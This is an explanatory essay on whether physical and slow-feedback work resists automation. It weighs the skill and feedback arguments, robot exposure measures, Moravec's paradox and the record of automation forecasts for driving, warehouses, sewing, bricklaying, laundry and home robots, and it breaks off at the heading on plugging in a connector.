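# Which physical tasks resist automation by AI, and whether slow feedback from the material world protects jobs

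## The claim that physical work will stay with people

For most of its history, automation meant machinery in fields and factories, and it threatened manual workers most. AI models now write, translate, program and analyse, all through a computer. Many people have therefore concluded that the safest jobs are those that can't be done through a computer, such as plumbing, nursing, wiring a house or running tests on a real engine.

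By 2025 this had become standard career advice. The Muse's *AI-proof Jobs*, a list of 22 occupations from a careers site, recommends a career in "the nuanced, physical world" and includes electricians, plumbers and mechanics. Elon Musk supplied the other half of the picture that autumn, when, as Alleyne (2025), in *Elon Musk Predicts AI ‘Tsunami’ Will Purge Desk Jobs*, reported, he warned that AI could soon wipe out desk jobs. A year later Alter (2026), in *Should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*, described a get-together at which one friend suggested that children should now train as plumbers and another added that the world would always need electricians. (Alter is less keen on bricklaying, which he calls a terrible job, and cites the injury figures.)

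Some of the advice rests only on present demand. Fore (2026), in *Skilled trades leaders admit ‘nothing is future-proof’*, reports that leaders at Ford and the workwear maker Carhartt think AI will help tradespeople without ending industry's need to fill 1.7 million skilled jobs a year. Employers seeking recruits are not neutral judges, and a shortage of technicians in 2026 is weak evidence about what a machine will be able to do in 2036, because it reflects how many people have trained and how much work there is.

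People who give a deeper reason usually make one of two arguments. The skill argument is that machines lack human hands and senses. The feedback argument is that work that depends on learning from physical tests can't go faster than the tests, so faster thinking does little to speed it up.

### The skill argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of the claim that physical work will stay with people. In CP24's *Godfather of AI says intellectually mundane jobs will disappear* (2025), he advises anyone who wants a safe career to "train to be a plumber." His reason, given in International Business Times' *'Godfather of AI' Says AI Can't Replicate Certain Jobs*, is that it will be a long time before AI is as good as people at physical manipulation. Manipulation here means grasping, moving, joining or reshaping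 objects by contact.

In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025), Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives two reasons why physical work might stay with people. First, AI models learn from records of the task they are meant to do, and the internet holds a vast store of language but no comparable store of physical movement. Realistic virtual worlds might generate movement data cheaply, but they are hard to build, and the alternative of making large numbers of real robots and having them move about is expensive. Second, even if general-purpose robots worked tomorrow, automating all manual jobs would take something like a billion of them, and manufacturers currently produce robots in the millions.

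Among physical skills, Todd recommends complex ones used in unpredictable, high-stakes places, such as overseeing surgery or wiring a data centre. He lists driving and other routine physical work among the skills with an uncertain future. He says jobs that need a physical presence should hold up "at least until robotics catches up", and Hinton's "long time" also implies a limit without giving a date. Both men are forecasting engineering progress. They can point to Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning tests are comparatively easy for machines while the perception and movement of a small child are hard, but this pattern need not hold for future machines.

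One weakness in the argument, unrelated to the rate of progress, is that it tends to assume a machine must do the work the way a hand does. A household dishwasher has no fingers or sense of touch, but it has replaced a great deal of scrubbing by spraying hot water at plates in a rack.

### The feedback argument

Even if robots had perfect hands, some work would still be slow because each step has to wait for a result from the physical world. Duraisamy (2025), a turbulence researcher, makes this case in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. A mathematician can check some proofs in milliseconds, but a company with a new aircraft design has to build prototypes and run thousands of hours of physical tests, then convince regulators, set up production lines and retrain pilots.

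He puts numbers on it with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *S* and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*).

However large *S* becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*). Duraisamy supposes that AI could address about 90% of what slows pure mathematics, which gives a ceiling of ten times the present speed. For commercial aviation he supposes 30%, which gives a ceiling of about 1.4 times. He treats these fractions as guesses and concedes that they could shift as AI improves. That matters a lot because the formula takes the amount of physical work as given. If AI helps produce a better first design that needs fewer prototypes, it reduces testing time as well as design time.

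Others have reached similar views through different arguments. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written about how the outside world limits what intelligence can speed up. In *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million*, Joseph Krause (2026) blames the slow discovery of materials for AI's failure to reach the "real economy". He runs Radical AI, a materials company, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that validation is the new bottleneck in science, now that AI agents can produce large numbers of ideas that need checking.

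The most concrete account comes from an investor's newsletter. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, Keil (2026) expects AI to design hardware better than any person, perhaps very soon, and thinks most of the trouble starts after the design is done. Somebody has to turn the file into an object. For a metal bracket, a machinist chooses the block of metal, how to clamp it, the tools and the order of cuts, and these choices introduce variation. Parts that each match their drawings still may not fit together, because small errors add up. Then somebody has to measure the result and get the measurements back into the computer. Keil's account draws on both arguments, since the machinist's judgement is a matter of skill and going from design to object to measurement and back is a matter of feedback.

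A fair amount of so-called physical delay comes from people and institutions. Keil opens with a drone that took him eight months to build. The parts arrived in February, and he forgot about them until June. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, includes ethics approvals, contracts between universities, hiring, visas and peer review among the processes that set the pace of research. Governments and universities could choose to shorten those delays. The feedback argument is strongest for a different sort of delay, the time a material takes to wear out.

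Some career advice relies on this argument. In the newsletter article *AI won't replace designers, it'll replace the ones who only render*, designgreybear advises designers to move into prototyping and testing, because some design problems have to be solved with physical tests. For example, a child-resistant cap must stay sealed when a toddler forces it but open for an elderly person with a weak grip, and designers find the right tolerances by testing it across age groups. University of Cincinnati's *What jobs won’t be replaced by AI?* (2026) likewise lists engineering among the safer careers, especially when "tied to real-world constraints".

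The cap needs a trial with toddlers and pensioners, but that doesn't mean a human designer must plan the trial, make the samples or interpret the results. The case for a human designer also depends on the skill argument, which some advisers make openly. In *Engineers Must Prepare for an AI-Driven Future*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), an expert named Englot sees good job security in research-focused engineering on the grounds that AI is far from doing physical tasks reliably. If AI became reliable at those tasks, his reason would no longer hold, even though the tests would still be slow.

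### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A job is made up of tasks, which are single units of work such as taping a carton shut or finding the fault in a boiler. Substitution means that a machine does a task in place of a person, rather than helping the person do it.

A job is a bundle of tasks, so it can survive the loss of one. Todd's example is the bank teller. From the mid-1990s, cash machines took over much of the work of counting money, and the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment kept rising until 2008. Then online banking took over far more of tellers' tasks, and employment fell.

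Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, last revised in August 2026, BLS cautions that the categories do not forecast employment or wages, and that a low rating does not make an occupation safe. BLS also uses the term more loosely than the definition above. It counts work that AI could "assist or complete", so its ratings don't separate work AI could help with from work it could do alone.

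The ratings also depend on which technology they cover. Most of the bureau's sources measure language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A low rating on that scale can mean only that a chatbot cannot lift anything, and a robot might still be able to do the work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) builds a separate index for robots, defined as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, and distinguishes the tasks they can perform from those where they compete on cost. For language models, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* distinguishes the tasks a model could do in theory from those people actually use it for.

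Exposure to robots also depends on where the work happens. A structured setting, such as an assembly line, is a workplace arranged so that objects, positions and events are predictable. A fixed program can be enough there, but not in an unstructured setting such as a private home. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science*, Lee of the laboratory-robot company Medra says that a manufacturer can build all the tools in place around the robot and be very successful, but "a lab is not a manufacturing line". The Korean reporter 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, writes that the Anthropic researchers distinguished settings designed for robots, moderately orderly ones such as warehouses, and unpredictable ones such as roads. A claim that a robot can do a task is therefore incomplete unless it names the setting.

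### Three meanings of "resists automation"

Someone who says that a task resists automation may mean any of the following:

- Machines cannot do it. No existing machine reaches the standard required, at any price.
- Machines cannot do it more cheaply. A machine can manage the task, but a person costs less.
- Nobody can hurry it. The task takes as long as it takes, whoever does it.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Finding out whether machines can do a task takes trials with the best machines available, in the setting where the work happens, and a failure counts only until the next machine appears. Whether a robot costs less than a worker depends on its price, upkeep, speed and working life, and on the local wage, so the same packing robot might save money in one country but not in another. The claim that nobody can hurry a task needs evidence of a physical process with a known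 duration and a reason why no one can shorten it.

Restaurant kitchens may lack robots because robots cost too much, even if they handle plates well enough, so the absence of robots doesn't show that they can't do the work. A video of a robot stacking plates shows that the machine can do the task at least once in that kitchen, but not whether any restaurant would save money by buying one. A steep fall in robot prices would immediately change the cost comparison without making any new task possible.

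The confusion is most misleading for slow tasks. A thousand-hour test takes just as long when a robot sets it up. Such slowness delays people and machines equally, so by itself it protects nobody's job. It could protect jobs if people have to be present during the slow part, or if AI lowers the cost of thinking and the slow part becomes so valuable that employers pay more for the people who work on it. Either might be true, but each needs its own evidence.

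Law and taste also keep some tasks with people. Merten, another expert in the ASME article, doubts that an AI will ever stamp a construction drawing. But the obstacle is responsibility for the drawing, and it would be just as great for a judge's ruling, which involves no physical skill.

### Four jobs

A hand packer in a warehouse puts goods into cartons, adds padding, and seals and labels the cartons. The setting is fairly structured and the motions repeat, so a robot could plausibly do the work. At first sight, though, it could not do it more cheaply than a person, and a warehouse manager who compared the robot's price with a packer's wage might keep the packer.

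The job of dishwasher is harder to classify at first glance. A machine already does the washing in most restaurant kitchens, but a person still scrapes plates, sorts a wet heap of cutlery and glass, loads racks, scours burnt pans, and puts everything away in a cramped room where other people are moving about. Machines might be unable to do this work because the objects are slippery, fragile and piled up at random. They might equally be able to do it, but at a price no restaurant would pay for a robot that stands idle between lunch and dinner.

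Repairing boilers and washing machines in people's homes, like other jobs, combines different kinds of tasks. Working out from the symptoms which part has failed is largely reasoning, and a language model may help with it or take it over. Removing the part requires physical manipulation in an unstructured setting. Every house is different, and the technician may have to reach behind three other parts or loosen a rusted screw. These difficulties make the job seem like the clearest case of work that machines cannot do.

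A test engineer develops a pump seal, which stops liquid from escaping where the turning shaft enters the casing. The engineer designs a seal, has it made, runs it in a pump on a test rig until it leaks or has lasted long enough, examines the wear, and changes the design. AI could speed this up somewhat by shortening each round, and much more by also reducing the number of rounds. If a round takes a week to design, a week to make, six weeks (about a thousand hours) on the rig and a week to analyse, the cycle time, or time for one full round, is nine weeks. An AI that did the design and analysis instantly would cut that to seven, a gain of less than a third in speed. If its designs were also good enough that the project needed two rounds instead of five, the whole project would shrink from 45 weeks to 14. Each seal would still spend six weeks on the rig, and somebody or something would still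 have to clamp it in place, notice that a bearing sounds wrong, and decide whether a leak at hour 700 came from the seal or from the rig.

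## Moravec's paradox and the record of predictions about physical tasks

Moravec's paradox comes from *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. He was describing the computers of his day, but people who give career advice treat his description as a forecast.

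Researchers, companies and economists have also made predictions about particular physical tasks, with specific dates. Many of those dates have passed, so those predictions can now be checked against what happened.

### Moravec's explanation

Moravec based his argument on evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grabbing things for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has been improving those skills all that time. He called abstract thought a "new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that the old skills are more complex than abstract thought such as algebra, and that people assume the opposite because the old skills take no conscious effort and algebra does.

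Arithmetic is the extreme case of a task that is hard for people and easy for machines. William Shanks spent years in the nineteenth century working out pi by hand to 707 decimal places, but a slip made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits within a few months. Human ancestors had no use for long division, so the brain does it badly and a cheap machine easily does better.

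Moravec (1998) also supports the claim with a calculation in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one such edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or about a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimates that matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

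Through the 1970s and most of the 1980s, AI researchers used machines that ran about one million instructions per second. That was enough to make some progress on chess, but robot vision needed a thousand times as much computing power for the processing that comes before recognising anything.

The scaling from retina to brain is crude. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his estimate rose tenfold when he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes. His adviser, John McCarthy, rejected the whole approach, holding that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note filed under the initials JMC, argues that the ideas of the time might fall short of human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power.

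Moravec never thought the gap was permanent, and he repeatedly predicted when it would close. In 1974 he estimated that an Apollo-scale effort could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was 20 years with a weapons laboratory's budget. In the mid-1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough in 2020 or 2030, and a decade later that a $1,000 one would be by about 2030. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he also predicted that computing power would grow a thousandfold within ten years, making possible robots with the senses and coordination of a reptile.

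Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. A top-end gaming graphics card now performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second and costs a couple of thousand dollars. Robots with human abilities have not arrived, however. Computing power may have been necessary, as Moravec said, but McCarthy was right that it would not be enough.

### The objection that nobody tested it

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the pattern is an artefact of which problems AI researchers find interesting. Nobody has tested the pattern properly, which would require taking a sample of all tasks, measuring how hard each is for people and for machines, and plotting one against the other.

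Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers seldom discuss either kind, because programmers solve the easy ones with little trouble and nobody makes progress on the hard ones.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of tasks could matter. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Half of the tasks that people find easy are also easy for machines, so knowing that a task is easy for people doesn't help predict whether it is easy for machines. Now suppose researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, because they find them boring. Every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice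 versa, so the paradox appears purely because of which tasks were chosen.

This is a good objection to the paradox as a law about all possible tasks. It has less force against the career advice, because the relevant tasks there are the ones employers pay for, not the ones researchers are curious about. No one earns a living by judging the brightness of photographs, and very few do it by deciphering lost scripts. The pattern might still fail among paid tasks, but showing that would require evidence about those tasks.

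Narayanan's second objection is stronger. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, but people stopped citing it after deep learning (the training of large neural networks on many examples) sharply improved object recognition around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but needed graphics processors fast enough to run them. This supports Moravec's explanation, since seeing did need enormous computing power. But it undermines the forecast that others draw from that explanation, because once researchers had the power, it took only a year or two for computers to gain a skill that had looked out of reach for decades.

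The essay also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec's examples included STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that planned how to stack blocks. Such programs worked only in small closed worlds with complete rules. Narayanan adds that AI still can't replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, but this claim has held up less well. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites Spotify's announcement that most of its developers now review AI-written code and no longer need to write their own. Still, reasoning was hardly the thin layer Moravec thought it was, since the models that write this code need a vast amount of computation.

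Narayanan suggests that machines get good at whatever they can practise with fast, accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each one, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are sound. This theory and Moravec's usually give the same predictions about physical skills, since grasping is both ancient and hard for a machine to practise. Their predictions differ for recognising objects in photographs, which machines mastered early. That skill is as old as any that Moravec had in mind, but a computer can easily practise it on labelled pictures. This is only one case, but it favours feedback over evolutionary age as the explanation, and it is a reason to ask how easily a machine could practise any given trade.

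### Driving

In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Levy and Murnane (2004) argued that computers do some kinds of information processing well and others badly. They chose driving as their example of work that computers could not take over. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, a newspaper columnist's blog post, reproduces their key passage, about a driver turning left against traffic. The driver has to judge the size, position and danger of oncoming cars, lights, shopfronts, trees and a traffic policeman. Levy and Murnane thought that putting this knowledge into software was "enormously difficult" outside highly structured situations.

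In spring 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles, with a $1 million prize for crossing about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle got a little over seven miles, which seemed to support predictions that driving would be hard to automate. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six finished a mock city course with moving traffic.

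Engineers found ways to give computers a driver's knowledge without first putting it into words, a step Levy and Murnane had assumed was necessary. The Stanford car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge used its laser readings of nearby ground to learn what drivable ground looked like in its camera images.

Google then hired several of the racers. According to the blog post, which draws on a *New Yorker* article by Burkhard Bilger, the company's founders first asked for 100,000 miles of driving on public roads, which the team completed in less than a year. The founders then set ten 100-mile routes around the San Francisco Bay Area, including the switchbacks of Lombard Street. A trip didn't count if the human driver touched the wheel or the brake. The team finished all ten in a year and a half. By about 2013 the cars had driven more than half a million miles without causing an accident,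 roughly twice the distance an average American drives between crashes.

But a person had always been there to take over in difficult situations. Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, thought that without that person the car could drive only about 50,000 miles on freeways before making a major mistake. He said of that risk, "You would never accept it." Rain was also a problem because the lasers bounced off shiny surfaces.

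Many forecasters paid more attention to the successful trips than to Thrun's caveat. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year; its first paying passengers rode in 2025, in one city, with an employee in the car. Others were more careful. American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It* reported that sober thinkers gave the self-driving family car "only a decade or two". In 2017 Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, predicted that self-driving cars would need another five to ten years to make left turns safely, according to a *Boston Globe* report cited in *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017). His forecast, which gave a range for one difficult manoeuvre, has held up well.

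Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. In July 2025 it announced that its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its researchers compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the same areas and found that Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury. There is less evidence on deaths, because American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles and a fair comparison needs many times that distance. Narayanan, who is skeptical of AI forecasts, considers self-driving cars much safer than human drivers.

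Levy and Murnane's example of driving as a task that resists automation held up for about 16 years. Most of the people who mocked it were also wrong about when driverless cars would arrive, and in 2026 people still drive nearly every car on the road.

It is unclear whether self-driving cars learned to drive as people do. Robotaxis run on streets that weren't rebuilt for them, among the same cyclists and double-parked vans that human drivers face. But Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, noted that engineers could store a detailed three-dimensional map of the road network in the car, "dramatically simplifying the navigation problem". The car also carries sensors that no driver has. A Google engineer thought a car had a bug when it slowed on a dark country road, then saw the deer it had detected. Companies also choose which cities to serve, and roads already have lanes, signals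 and rules. Levy and Murnane had made an exception for highly structured situations, and the engineers supplied some of the missing structure. Driving also requires avoiding contact with objects, so the car doesn't face the difficulties that contact creates.

Forecasters expected trucks to be automated first, since motorways are simpler than city streets. *RoboTruckers*, a draft book chapter on the trade, collects their forecasts. In 2016 the White House expected automation to threaten or substantially alter between 1.3 and 1.7 million driving jobs. Goldman Sachs estimated losses of about 300,000 jobs a year, enough to eliminate an occupation of two million in under seven years. Losses on that scale have not happened. The International Transport Forum forecast that demand for drivers in the US and Europe would fall by 50 to 70% by 2030, which is still four years away.

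One reason is that truckers do much more than drive. They secure loads, keep food at the right temperature, inspect the truck twice a day, make repairs and shuffle between loading bays. Early demonstrations also relied on a lot of help. When an autonomous truck carried 50,000 cans of beer across 120 miles of Colorado, it had a safety driver and was accompanied by four police cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks. *RoboTruckers* predicts "a gradual slope, not a steep cliff", which describes the last decade well, though the change could still speed up.

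### Picking goods in a warehouse

In 2004 Levy and Murnane gave another example of an unsolved problem: crossing a crowded room to take an apple from a bowl, which a four-year-old can do. Warehouse companies face a version of this problem millions of times a day, and at first they avoided both parts of it, moving through a crowded space and picking up an object.

A picker in a traditional warehouse walks along shelves and takes down the items in an order. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, used low robots to carry whole shelves to the picker. Frey and Osborne explain that the robots located themselves using bar-code stickers on the floor, so they didn't need to recognise anything else on the way. Kiva automated the walking by changing the warehouse, but a person still picked the items.

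Grasping took longer to automate. At Amazon's 2015 robotics contest, the winning robot took 20 minutes to pick ten of 12 items from a shelf, which would have taken a warehouse worker a minute or two. Jeff Bezos predicted in 2019 that robots would master grasping within ten years. In 2025, Amazon said its Vulcan robot, which has a sense of touch, could handle about three-quarters of the types of items the company stocked.

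In warehouses, robots have acquired part of the human skill of handling goods, helped by tidy bins and known products. Anthropic counts warehouse jobs, along with driving, among those highly exposed to today's robots. Jeff Bezos's prediction that robotic grasping would be solved by 2029 could still come true, but the quarter of the stock that robots can't yet handle may be the hardest. That matters for hand packers, who work with the same goods.

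### Sewing and bricklaying

Sewing machines mechanised stitching in the nineteenth century, but people still guide most of the cloth by hand because it stretches, slides and folds when pushed. In 2016 the International Labour Organization judged that 88% of Cambodia's wage workers in textiles, clothing and footwear were at high risk of losing their jobs to automation. Ten years later, the country's clothing factories still rely on people at sewing machines.

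In 2016, the inventor Jonathan Zornow got an ordinary industrial robot to sew a whole T-shirt. He soaked the fabric in a water-soluble plastic, which made it stiff enough for the robot to handle like sheet metal, and rinsed the finished shirt to soften it again. This avoided the problem of handling soft cloth without solving it. The method also adds a soak and a rinse to every garment, and manufacturers have not adopted it on any scale.

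Bricklaying looks easier to automate because bricks are hard and all the same shape. In 2015 the Australian company Fastbrick Robotics announced a machine that would lay 1,000 bricks an hour and put up a house in two days. Three years later its truck-mounted robot built the walls of a three-bedroom house in under three days. The company came fairly close to its claim partly by changing how the wall was made. The robot lays large blocks and joins them with adhesive, so it doesn't have to spread wet mortar or tap each brick level. The house was a demonstration, and people still lay nearly all the world's bricks.

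Builders can also reduce their need for bricklayers by moving construction off site. Frey and Osborne observed that building sites are irregular and exposed to the weather, and that prefabrication avoids most of this by assembling parts in a factory, where robots can work under controlled conditions. They described the method as increasingly widespread, particularly in Japan. Prefabrication may therefore threaten bricklayers' jobs even if robots can't lay bricks on a muddy site.

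### Laundry

In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley gave a two-armed robot a pile of towels it had not seen before. The robot picked each one up, turned it in front of its cameras until it found the corners, and folded it. It succeeded with all 50 towels in the trial and took about 25 minutes on each.

The result was important because the towels arrived crumpled rather than laid out for the robot. It also made it easy to suppose that only speed remained to be improved. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers promised households a clothes-folding cabinet and went bankrupt in 2019. More recently, robots have folded shirts in company videos using learned policies, which are programs trained to turn what a robot senses into its next movement.

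Those videos can mislead. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a clip may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene the company arranged to avoid trouble, with editing that hides the robot's real speed. Outsiders can't check by trying the robot themselves, as they can with a chatbot.

In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung describes a humanoid that ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Yet no robot can reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing board. A running track is predictable, but a shirt may be inside out, with one sleeve under another garment, and lifting one corner moves all the rest. The robot's record is a problem for the simple form of Moravec's paradox, which says that older skills are harder to automate, because running is as old a skill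 as any. The unpredictability of the material seems to matter more than the age of the skill.

Washing machines took over most of the labour of washing clothes long ago, without copying the movements of human hands. Hotel laundries also have folding machines, but a worker feeds in the edge of each sheet, and sheets are always rectangular. Clothes at home come in many shapes, and people would probably have to change what they wear before a simple machine could fold them. Folding clothes is therefore one of the few cases here in which a machine may have to learn something close to the human skill.

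### Frey and Osborne's forecast

Predictions about single tasks do not show how accurate forecasts are across a whole economy. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University made the best-known economy-wide forecast in 2013. They argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence.

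Frey and Osborne listed several problems under perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble identifying objects in clutter, handling irregular objects, and noticing and correcting their own mistakes, such as dropping something. Engineers had yet to build good robot hands that were soft, yielded under pressure and had a useful sense of touch. Existing solutions did not cope reliably with small variations in a task, which a machine might repeat thousands of times a day. (A robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 and makes 5,000 attempts a day fails 50 times a day.) Frey and Osborne doubted that engineers would fully solve these problems within a decade or two.

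Frey and Osborne, in *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, also predicted that the setting would determine the order of automation, with automated workers appearing in warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes and offices. This has been about right for robots but not for office work, because language models can be used in offices without having to move around them.

To apply these bottlenecks to jobs, Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating those labels to job features such as finger dexterity and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American jobs. Frey and Osborne described these jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years,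 "perhaps a decade or two", but newspapers mostly reported only the 47%.

"The Future of Employment" includes an example that shows how hard it is to judge which jobs can be automated. It presents the dishwasher's job as easy to automate because it takes little social intelligence. The job does take little social intelligence, but handling a heap of wet cutlery and glass in a cramped kitchen is a nearly perfect example of the paper's own perception and manipulation bottleneck.

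Critics soon compared the scores with what happened to jobs. Coelli and Borland (2019) wrote that after six years the predictions had been "anything but accurate". IndustryWeek reported that between 2013 and 2021 employment rose by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, the occupation with the highest risk score, and fell by 8.9% among recreational therapists, who had the lowest. Across all occupations, higher risk went with weaker job growth, but the correlation was only 0.26, which means the scores account for about 7% of the variation in job growth.

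ITIF, a technology think tank, adds in *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) that US productivity growth had been weak since 2013. If machines had replaced a large part of the workforce, output per worker should have risen, but no such effect appeared in the figures. ITIF also remarked that AI could by then draw pictures but couldn't produce a robot that lays carpet.

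More recent data fit the forecast slightly better. Broady and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2024, employment was weaker in occupations with high and moderate risk scores than in those with low ones, although wages rose in all three groups. Economic growth could also have hidden much of automation's effect on jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, occupations grew by 12.9% on average between 2014 and 2024, about twice what it had projected.

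Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, and they acknowledged that wages, regulation and public resistance would affect how much automation took place. Their critics counted jobs, but an occupation can be automatable and still grow, as bank telling did until 2008. However, a forecast of capability with no firm date and no prediction about employment is hard to refute, and therefore a poor basis for choosing a trade.

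The bottlenecks are a better test of Frey and Osborne's predictions than the 47% figure, and the result partly supports Moravec. Frey and Osborne thought creative and social work would stay with people for a decade or two. They noted that the programs of the day failed even at conversation by text. Within ten years chatbots were writing fluent prose, and in one experiment that Broady and colleagues cite, people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human ones. Of the three bottlenecks, the physical one has lasted longest.

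Broady and colleagues believe it is narrowing as well. Their examples include a four-legged robot that returns shuttlecocks at badminton and a humanoid, Atlas, that recovers when it drops something. Frey and Osborne said robots couldn't do the latter, so the Atlas example is some evidence of narrowing. But badminton involves one light object of known shape and almost no contact, and neither machine has been shown to be capable of a full day's work in a home kitchen.

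### Robots for the home

Forecasters have done worst with household robots. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst interviewed by *TIME* expected personal robots to start selling in earnest about a decade later. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) collected published predictions of this sort and plotted the year the robots were expected against the year of the forecast. They titled the plot "Robotics is always about a decade away" and judged the forecasts overoptimistic so far.

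If forecasters always predict a date about ten years away, they can't be tracking progress very closely. Someone who learned in 1995 that the 1983 forecast had failed should have changed either the method or the date, and most people seem to have changed the date.

The plot is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Until household robots arrive, any forecast whose date has passed must have been too early, and no forecast can yet have proved too late. The plot can therefore show only optimistic errors, as a chart of driverless taxi forecasts would have in 2019. It also tends to leave out sceptics, because someone who says "not for a very long time" gives no date to plot. Levy and Murnane's view of driving, for example, was too pessimistic, but it would not have appeared on such a chart.

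*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that Musk thinks public sales of Tesla's humanoid could start by the end of 2027, for as little as $20,000. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia claimed in January that humanoids would reach human-level ability during 2026. The year is nearly over, and they have not. Also in January, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that none of the companies making humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. Musk and Huang both sell into this market, and Musk's record on robotaxis is a reason to add several years to his forecasts about robots.

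Bhamidipaty and colleagues nevertheless think the robots are now coming, citing recent successes in controlling robots with general-purpose models. They compare the old forecasts to the false alarms of the boy who cried wolf, whose final warning was true but ignored.

### What late arrivals can predict

Forecasters' long record of missed dates is good reason to discount any date from a company with robots to sell, and most dates based on a demonstration. Ordinary use can also come long after a first success. A public taxi service without drivers began 15 years after the desert race of 2005, and Narayanan recalls that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. A tradesperson would probably see a capable robot coming years before it took much work away.

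That delay could shrink because, as Moravec noted in 1998, each animal has to learn for itself, while one robot's training can be copied into any number of others. Fung replies, in effect, that copying has limits, because a skill that one robot has learned may not suit another with different hands, joints and cameras. Identical robots avoid this problem, so a manufacturer that sells millions of the same model could spread a new skill much faster than a trade can retrain its members.

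Past failure to automate a task is a poor guide to whether machines will ever do it. Forty years of failure at object recognition gave little indication of the breakthrough in 2012, because the failures were caused by a lack of computing power, which had since been overcome. Anyone who argues that plumbing will stay safe because robots have disappointed before would need to show that the old obstacle remains.

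A rate drawn from many tasks is more useful than anecdotes. Anthropic estimates that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't do. If that rate continued, they would be able to do half of the work now beyond them in about 34 years, and about 60% in the 45 years between someone starting a trade at 20 and retiring at 65. The estimate covers only what robots are able to do, not what they cost, and a 50-year average smooths out any sudden jumps. It also doesn't show which trades robots would be able to do first, so a plumber and a hand packer could have very different careers at the same average rate.

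## Why handling objects is hard for machines

A person can push a USB plug into a socket in a few seconds with almost no thought. A robot has to find both parts, reach for the plug, grip it, carry it to the socket and adjust its aim until the plug goes in. Different things go wrong at each stage, and better cameras fix only some of them.

### Plugging in a connector

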